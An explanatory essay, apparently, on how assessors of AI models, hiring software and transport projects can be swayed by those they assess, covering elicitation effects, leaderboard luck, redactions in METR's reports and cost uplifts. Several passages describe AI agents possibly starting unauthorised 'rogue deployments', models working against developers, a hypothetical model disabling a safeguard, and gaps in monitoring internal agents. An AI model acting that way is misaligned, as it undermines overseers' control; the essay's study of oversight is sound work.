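Scale AI, which supplies training data, has a related conflict because it runs leaderboards that rank AI models, including some made by its customers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* examines whether such a company could favour its customers' models even if it acted in good faith. The researchers used the AI models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the expert staff of two rival data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. Both stand-ins then judged the new models' replies to 805 queries.

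| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The model trained on GPT-4o's answers did almost 12 percentage points better when GPT-4o was the judge than when Claude was. Neither new model had seen the test questions, so the gap probably arose because each judge favoured the style of the model trained on its answers. The experiment used a single pair of AI systems in place of people, so it cannot show whether the effect exists at Scale AI or how large it is.

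An assessor can also have a financial tie to its client's competitor. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement. He adds that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

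### HireVue's narrow audit

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants, partly from recorded video interviews. In January 2021 it announced that an outside audit had found its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditor was O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, a firm founded by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for her criticism of unfair algorithms.

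Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and described it in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021). The audit covered only a set of ready-made tests for people early in their careers, and he thought it did not support a claim about HireVue's assessments in general. A job applicant who saw the announcement could not have known whether the auditors had looked at the test they were about to take.

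Engler's account shows that HireVue publicized a narrow audit in broad terms, but not that it chose the narrow scope to avoid a bad result or that its other products were biased. A standard product that many employers use is a reasonable choice for a first audit. HireVue could have kept the limited scope and avoided the problem by naming the product in its announcement.

The scope of an assessment can also shrink between a promise and a contract. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners doing valuable investigations, but says the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment. Readers who remember the pledge and see four respected names may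 assume that the assessors have unrestricted access.

### How effort changes a score

Two assessors can give the same model the same questions and get quite different scores. Much depends on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and prompting a tester uses to bring out what a model can do.

| Condition | Choice that tends to lower the score | Choice that tends to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's time | A few days, with the first working set-up | Weeks of finding and fixing failures |
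| Model's working time | A tight limit on computing | Room for long reasoning |
| Tools | Text only | Running code, searching the web, keeping notes |
| Attempts | One answer per question | Many answers, then a choice of the best |
| Version | An early copy, or one that refuses dangerous requests | The final copy, or one trained not to refuse |

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it published two scores for the model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. With a simple set-up, the model scored 63.7% on the 489 tasks that ran on Anthropic's systems. In the second set-up, the model made several attempts at each task. Anthropic discarded attempts that broke the software's existing tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. The same model then scored 70.3%, solving about 32 more tasks. Anthropic explained both set-ups, so a careful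 reader could tell which score applied to ordinary use.

The gap was larger for OpenAI's o3, and its cause is less certain. In April 2025, after the model's public release, Epoch AI ran its own test on FrontierMath and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced in December. Epoch AI said that OpenAI might have used a more powerful set-up or more computing, and that the two tests used different selections of problems. The released model also differed from the December one. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (2025) noted that the December results had also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's. OpenAI's announcement had stressed the higher figure.

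Repeated attempts can have an even greater effect on tests of dangerous abilities. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that breaks into a test server on 5% of tries will succeed at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time, and in fifty tries about 92% of the time. A report could accurately state any of these figures, but the right one depends on the threat. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked and can keep trying, so the 5% figure understates the danger. A novice with ten conflicting sets of laboratory instructions may not know which is correct, so a success rate over ten tries would overstate the danger.

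Refusals can lower a score too. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of a set of questions about weapons but refuses a random half of the set. It will score about 40%. That score reflects what an ordinary user would get from the model, but understates what someone would get after finding a way round the refusals.

A developer facing a safety threshold has a reason to prefer quick tests of dangerous abilities, run on a model that refuses dangerous requests, while it works for weeks on the coding scores that customers will see. An outside assessor with little time can produce the same imbalance without meaning to. In April 2025, METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time using only simple set-ups, and that it expected higher scores with more effort.

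AI developers sometimes choose demanding tests despite the incentive to avoid them. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see how dangerous they could become. Anyone can download and retrain these models, so testing only the released version would have been a poor measure of the risk. METR gave OpenAI recommendations on these experiments. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained models fell short of its threshold for high risk, a result that still suited the company but came from a more demanding test.

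The pairs of scores for Claude and o3 show that effort and model version can change a result substantially. But both pairs measure abilities that developers like to advertise, and neither is evidence that a developer chose weak elicitation to get under a safety threshold. Outsiders would find that hard to detect, because a low score could come from either a weak test or a weak model.

A developer can also change the system after the assessor has tested it. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He accepts that the updated safeguards may be robust, but objects that the public has to take a private company's word for it. A late change may well improve the system, particularly if it fixes a fault the assessor found, but the assessor's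 report then describes a version that nobody will use, and readers may take it as evidence about the released version.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by the organisation LMArena, lets visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Developers can privately test unreleased models there before choosing one to launch.

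*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested in the months before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Luck tends to inflate the best of so many scores, as it does the highest of several honest forecasts.

To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies' scores differed by 17 points. A lead of that size means winning only about 52% of contests, but it can move a model up several places because many models on the leaderboard have similar scores. Two slightly different versions of another model finished 38 points apart. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by around 100 points.

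LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said that its policy on private testing had been public for more than a year, and that it published only the score of the model a developer released, not the highest score from testing. It also said that the simulation was flawed because the simulation treated real differences in quality as luck.

Both sides are partly right, because when a developer tests ten versions and releases the best, part of that version's lead is genuine and part is luck. New votes after the release will gradually remove the luck, as long as they count for more than the old ones. The genuine part will remain, but it measures how well the model pleases the leaderboard's visitors, which the developer may have achieved with a friendlier tone and longer answers. The simulation does not separate the two parts, so 100 points probably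 overstates the bias. The identical copies give cleaner evidence of luck, but there is only one pair.

The count of private versions is also uncertain, because the researchers identified them largely by asking anonymous models who had made them, and models sometimes get this wrong. A researcher at Google DeepMind disputed the paper's figures for Google. Several of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and so has a reason to dislike the leaderboard's rules. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research group, told TechCrunch that LMArena had not disputed the preliminary findings when the researchers shared them.

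Meta's launch of Llama 4 provides firmer evidence than the simulation. Meta advertised that Maverick, one of the new models, ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard. It had earned that rank with an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, as its announcement mentioned, rather than the version the public could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the leaderboard's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena changed the policy and added the public version, which ranked 32nd.

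## How AI companies control what assessors learn and publish

The company being assessed controls the models, records and staff that the assessor needs. It may also have a contractual right to block or delay the report, or to cut parts of it. In May 2026 METR described how companies' powers, and its own wish to stay on good terms with them, had affected one of its reports.

### METR's pilot with four companies

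For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to stop them.

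METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all of them. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR regarded this as a meaningful improvement because some earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval.

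However, a company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of its information. Suppose five companies join such an exercise and an assessor would rate their risk at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 out of 10, an average of 4. If the riskiest company leaves, the average falls to 3, and readers who never knew about it will think the industry safer than it is. Nothing suggests that any company left METR's pilot, but readers could not have known either way from a list of those that stayed. Each company could also threaten to leave during an argument over wording.

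The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admitted was subjective. The companies redacted several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not note those redactions. METR set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions because, it said, its work depends on strong relationships with companies. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

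A careful assessor would drop weak and marginal claims anyway, but doing so biases the report if equally weak claims in the company's favour stay in. Transit planners could inflate their forecasts in a similar way, by looking for errors only in the low ones. Leaving out comparisons between companies mainly helps the one with the worst safeguards, because a regulator or customer cannot tell which it is.

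METR wrote that it stood by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations", and called the pilot an excellent step forward. Its view deserves some weight because METR knows what it left out, disclosed its compromises voluntarily and still published an uncomfortable conclusion. But people are poor judges of their own leniency, and the agents in the experiment by Moore and colleagues greatly underestimated how much their role had influenced their valuations.

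A reader who commented on METR's summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was a fair description of a voluntary pilot, but it became a little less true in September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised to admit outside evaluators, because a company that shut them out would now have to explain why.

### Changing the document under review

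A company can also respond to a critical review by rewriting the reviewed document. METR told Anthropic that the section on automated research in its February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the miscounted survey answer, METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote a second review to cover the changes.

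Someone who read only the second review would not have learned what Anthropic was at first prepared to argue. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended the original.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not examine whether Anthropic had good reason to withhold that evidence. When a company summarises its evidence from the start, there are no blacked-out paragraphs to show readers that something is missing.

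### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the contracts then under negotiation told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies were worried that findings could reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working inside their offices could take what they learned to rivals.

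*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies insisted on strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

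Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and sign off reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. A new evaluator may well misread a test result, but Anthropic could point out the mistake if it only had a right to comment on the draft, whereas a right of sign-off also lets it block a report that contains no mistakes.

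Anthropic's account of its established evaluators also did not fit every contract then in force. A week after the Reuters story, METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, published another review that Anthropic had the right to veto. Jurkovic and colleagues explained that they had started work under older terms and expected future reviews to have different ones. Anthropic may have been describing the new terms to Reuters.

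The companies and evaluators also discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams. An observer could stop an evaluator from copying secrets, but staff may be less frank about a safety problem while a colleague from another department is listening. Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR agreed in November to work at OpenAI while it also had a team at Anthropic, so any such rule evidently applies to individuals and not to whole organisations. It would protect secrets but make it harder for anyone to compare two companies' safeguards at first hand.

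### What the contracts allow

| Arrangement | Can the company block the report? | What can it remove? | What readers learn about cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | No, but it could leave silently | Any non-public information about itself | Cuts that METR judged highly relevant |
| METR's review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Yes | Any part of the review | METR stated that there were none |
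| METR's assessment inside Anthropic, published November 2026 | No | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
| Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | No, but OpenAI may ask for a delay | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How cuts affect Apollo's conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

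Anthropic did not use its veto in October and removed nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not alter any conclusion. But even an unused veto gives assessors a reason to soften a finding before they send the client a draft, and comparing that draft with the published version would not reveal this. There is no evidence that METR softened any findings.

Anthropic gave up the veto for METR's embedded team. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company announced employee-like access for the team. It explained that it could not make everything public itself, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Anthropic kept a right to redact, which it described as narrow. Its other evaluators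 have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, give assessors some of the internal resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the first phase does not cover other runs. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

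Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against OpenAI's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it could not assess.

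OpenAI may not have a finding cut simply because it is unfavourable, which is an important protection, but it may still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and damaging findings often rest on such evidence. If monitoring records show that a model disabled a safeguard, OpenAI can object that the records are confidential without mentioning that they are embarrassing. Apollo could then report the finding and explain that readers cannot see the evidence, but readers would have to decide how far to trust Apollo.

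A right to ask for a delay may also matter more in AI than in public works, because a company can replace a model or a safeguard within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of one lag in reporting. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, but they were describing the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI said it had since fixed the faults that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this. Assessors have good reason to let a company repair a security hole before they describe it publicly, but the delay means that outsiders first hear of the problem together with the company's assurance that it has been fixed.

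### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and METR's two responses in November offer a rare chance to compare what a company published with what an outsider read in private. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research by AI is a plausible cause.

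Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from numbers in the private version that the acceleration was 1.97 according to one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

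The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but how much it left out depends on how uncertain the estimate was. If the error followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeded two would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance, and the company could fairly say that it had published its best guess. Readers still did not learn that Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. In the Clem7 share offer, investors likewise saw one forecast but not the forecasters' doubts about it.

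METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked on its own assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Because this estimate describes October, it does not prove that Anthropic's sentence was wrong in August. METR's separate review covered the earlier period and found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. That judgement reached the public almost four months after the date it described.

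Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented", and Brinsa reports that it exceeded METR's expectations. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without asking to try the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny adds that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A company that ends an inquiry at that stage has no finding to redact, and readers know about this case only because METR mentioned it.

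METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

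Readers must therefore rely mainly on the benchmark results. METR used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests.

| Analysis of benchmark scores | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

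A sceptic could reasonably conclude from these figures that the answer is 1.4. METR had other reasons for its answer of about two, but it could not publish most of them. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different figure.

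Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This reason is credible, since a rival would like to know how a competitor doubled its pace and where the remaining bottlenecks are. A month earlier, one of Reuters' sources had said that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an assessor needs to judge risk. Research speed is probably an extreme case of that overlap. A company would find it harder to argue that publishing other information, such as how often a monitoring system misses bad behaviour, would speed up its rivals.

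The redactions left the awkward conclusion visible but removed much of the support for it, so outsiders could not tell whether METR had been too harsh or too gentle. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, had described the general problem in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators explain their evidence and methods, it becomes harder for companies to "get away with engaging overly-friendly evaluators".

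Cotra thought METR had come close to this in an August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra believed a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as its authors. METR said readers of the November assessment had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so the pressure it had described in May remained.

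A legislature could in principle get round the redactions. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should ask for the full report and subpoena Anthropic if necessary. Lawmakers could then check METR's reasoning without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors, provided they kept it confidential and had someone who could follow it.

Anthropic changed its public position within days. In the week of METR's report, it told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not prove that METR's work caused the change, since Anthropic had its own data and securities law gives companies strong reasons to warn investors.

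### What employees can tell an assessor

Records seldom show why a company shortened a test or ignored a warning, so assessors also need to talk to staff. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

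The rule is sensible because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong, out of date or a joke. It also works quite well for claims that can be checked against records. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs. But if the engineer says that a manager asked the team to stop looking for further failures, there may be no record of it, and OpenAI would have to confirm an accusation against itself before Apollo could publish it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only that the company had declined to attest to something, and readers could not tell whether it was trivial or serious.

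Employees also have to be willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it signed the four agreements, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

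The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts may describe the same conduct, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule by passing on information that an assessor needs. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers disclosed, what they had permission to disclose and how OpenAI treats similar breaches unrelated to safety. That information is not public. HS2 Ltd eventually admitted before a tribunal that it had ended Stephen Cresswell's contract because of his disclosures, but OpenAI has made no such admission.

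Even if OpenAI acted properly, its remaining staff may have become more cautious. An employee who is unsure which documents an outside assessor may see can avoid risk by sharing fewer. The assessor would then get less information, even though nobody had ordered staff to withhold it. A written list of what staff may share, agreed with the assessor before work starts, would reduce this uncertainty.

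### Hiring audits in New York City

AI companies mostly negotiate their own terms of publication, but a government has tried to impose them in one field. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and post a summary of the results.

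The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. The city's law does not ban a tool with a low ratio, but an employer that publishes one may give evidence to people who want to sue it.

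An employer can often avoid publishing a bad result without openly breaking the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer that gets a bad result can conclude that its recruiters make the real decisions, and that the law therefore never required it to commission the audit or publish the result.

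For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. An employer without a report may have no tool that the law covers, so the researchers could not tell how many of the employers without one were breaking it. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Without seeing the unpublished audits, no one can tell whether the tools were that even-handed or employers with worse results kept them private.

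The city has not searched thoroughly for employers that should have published audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department also relied on complaints but received only two in two years. Job applicants are unlikely to complain about a missing audit if they do not know that software has rejected them.

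## How reference-class forecasts and optimism-bias uplifts work

Disclosure rules like New York's do little if nobody can see what a client left out. Transport departments have tried a correction that does not require that knowledge. The optimism-bias uplift raises a new estimate by an amount based on errors in past estimates, so the amount is the same whether the estimators were hopeful, dishonest or unlucky.

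The idea goes back to 1979, when Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people tend to neglect how similar cases turned out, and that this was perhaps the major source of error in forecasting. People usually concentrate on the details of the case at hand, which Kahneman and Lovallo later called the "inside view". They called forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases the "outside view". Suppose a couple planning a new kitchen add up the time for each job and arrive at six weeks, which is the inside view. If they ask twenty neighbours and hear that most new kitchens took about ten weeks, they have an outside view, and they don't need to know whether the plumber or the tiler will be late.

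Engineers who take the inside view still list what might go wrong and estimate the likelihood and cost of each problem. They then run a computer simulation that combines these estimates into a range of costs, with a probability for each. In their *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier call the result subjective, even though it looks scientific, because the inputs are usually the team's best guesses.

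### From past projects to an uplift

A reference-class forecast replaces those guesses with records, in five steps.

1. Choose the reference class, a set of completed projects that resemble the new one.
2. For each past project, divide the actual cost by the estimate, after removing inflation. A ratio of 1.3 means an overrun of 30%.
3. Put the ratios in order, from lowest to highest.
4. Decide what chance of an overrun is acceptable.
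5. Find the ratio that all but that share of the past projects stayed within, and subtract 1. The result is the uplift.

If *p* is the accepted chance of an overrun, and *Q*(1 − *p*) is the ratio that a share 1 − *p* of past projects did not exceed, then

uplift = *Q*(1 − *p*) − 1

budget = estimate × (1 + uplift)

Suppose ten tram lines cost 0.90, 0.98, 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.28, 1.35, 1.50, 1.70 and 2.40 times their estimates. A city that accepts a 20% risk of going over budget uses the eighth ratio, 1.50, because eight of the ten lines cost that much or less. Its uplift is 50%, so an estimate of £200 million becomes a budget of £300 million. A city that accepts a 50% risk uses the fifth ratio, 1.20, and budgets £240 million.

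Ten projects is a small sample. The ten ratios create eleven gaps, with one below the lowest, nine between neighbours and one above the highest. If the next line is like the others, its ratio is equally likely to land in any of them. Three gaps lie above the eighth ratio, so the risk of an overrun is 3 in 11, or 27%, rather than the 20% the city thought it had accepted. With 46 past projects, the same calculation gives 21%.

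The right level of risk depends on who pays. A city with one line and no other money needs a high uplift. A government that builds many lines can use savings on one to cover overruns on another, but the 50% figure may still be too low. The ten ratios above average about 1.35, which is that high mainly because one line cost 2.4 times its estimate. A government that budgeted for all ten with an uplift of 20% would run short.

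### The British rules

Britain's Treasury commissioned the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald to collect evidence for its Green Book, the manual that departments use to appraise spending proposals. In 2002 the firm reviewed 50 large public projects from the previous 20 years and found that they had cost an average of 38% more than estimated. It then gave each type of project an upper uplift, for sponsors that managed risk badly, and a lower one, for sponsors that managed it well. The uplifts ranged from 3% to 44% for standard civil engineering and from 6% to 66% for non-standard work, which is unusually novel or difficult.

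Under this system a sponsor starts at the upper figure and reduces it by showing that it has dealt with the causes of past overruns. Mott MacDonald assigned each cause a share of the optimism bias. For non-standard civil engineering, an inadequate business case accounted for 35%, so a sponsor with a perfect business case could cut its uplift from 66% to about 43%. Although the upper figure comes from past projects, the reductions depend on somebody's judgement of the new one.

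HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* told departments to make "explicit, empirically based adjustments" to costs, benefits and durations, and encouraged them to collect better data of their own. The transport department hired Flyvbjerg and Cowi. In *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004), Flyvbjerg used 252 European and North American projects from his group's database to calculate uplifts for capital costs.

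| Type of project | Past projects | Uplift at 50% risk of overrun | Uplift at 20% risk | Uplift at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 83% |

A metro estimated at £300 million therefore needs a budget of £420 million for a 50% risk of overrun, or £471 million for a 20% risk. The document gives the second figure as £504 million, apparently because somebody used the 10% column. These uplifts apply to the estimate at the decision to build and are added to a standard budget that already includes the usual contingencies.

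Most of the roads were British, but only three of the railways and four of the bridges and tunnels were. Flyvbjerg found no significant difference between British and foreign projects, though he acknowledged that so few British railways made for a weak test. The choice of projects matters most at the cautious end of the table, where the uplift depends on a small number of bad projects. In 2007, Flyvbjerg reported a cost forecast for the Zuiderzee Line, a proposed Dutch railway, based on 68 rail projects. It raised the sponsor's estimate of €4,084 million to €5,660 million at a 50% risk of overrun and €6,698 million at a 20% risk, which are uplifts of 39% and 64%. The first is almost the same as in the British table, but the second is seven points higher.

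The transport department's 2006 rules combined the two sets of figures in an odd way. For rail, the uplift fell from 66% when a sponsor first defined a project to 40% when it chose among options, and then to 6% at detailed design, on top of the average result of the sponsor's own risk analysis. The 40% came from Flyvbjerg's data, which measured overruns from the final decision to build, but the rules applied it at an earlier stage. By that final decision, the rules required only Mott MacDonald's 6%, which in effect removed most of the outside view just before ministers committed the money. Flyvbjerg and Budzier argue that the data do not support so low a figure.

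By 2019 the guidance had been criticised for relying on data from 2002, according to a notice on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2019). The Department for Transport paid a consultancy £64,000 for new research. Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* adds more past projects to each class and follows estimates through two earlier stages of the business case as well as the final one, which should reduce the mismatch. The department's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* notes that the research also covers delays and missing benefits, for which the 2004 work had too little data. The department has since published the new curves in a workbook for sponsors. Its current instructions, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, require an uplift that takes an outside view.

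### The Edinburgh tram

The method was first used on a real project in Edinburgh. Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes its use in planning the city's proposed tram Line 2. A year or two later, the team preparing the city's tram network dropped the official uplift.

The final business case of December 2007 put the base cost of the first phase, from the airport to Newhaven, at £449.1 million. The team added about £49 million for risk and said there was only a 10% chance that the total would be too low. The Scottish government and the council had committed up to £545 million. Applying the 2004 rail uplifts to the same base cost gives very different budgets.

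| Method | Risk of overrun | Addition to base cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's risk analysis | 10% | 11% | £498 million |
| 2004 rail uplift | 50% | 40% | £629 million |
| 2004 rail uplift | 20% | 57% | £705 million |
| 2004 rail uplift | 10% | 68% | £754 million |

The team removed the uplift in stages. Official guidance classed light rail as non-standard civil engineering, with an uplift of 66%, but in 2005 the team treated the tram as standard and started from 44%. Mott MacDonald's class of standard projects consisted of three roads. The team then reduced the 44% to 24%, citing progress in managing "all of the 237 identified project risks". The engineering firm Arup, which reviewed the plans, warned that the team's way of averaging these improvements had probably made the uplift too low.

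In 2006 the team abandoned the uplift. It argued that its risk allowance, set at the 90% level of its own simulation, was already larger than the official formula required. In their report, Flyvbjerg and Budzier check this claim against the December 2007 figures for both planned phases. The base cost was £528.4 million and the simulation's average risk was £38.6 million, for a total of £567 million. Adding 6% of that total, £34 million, to the average risk gives the £72.6 million allowance that the formula required, but the team had allowed only £51.6 million.

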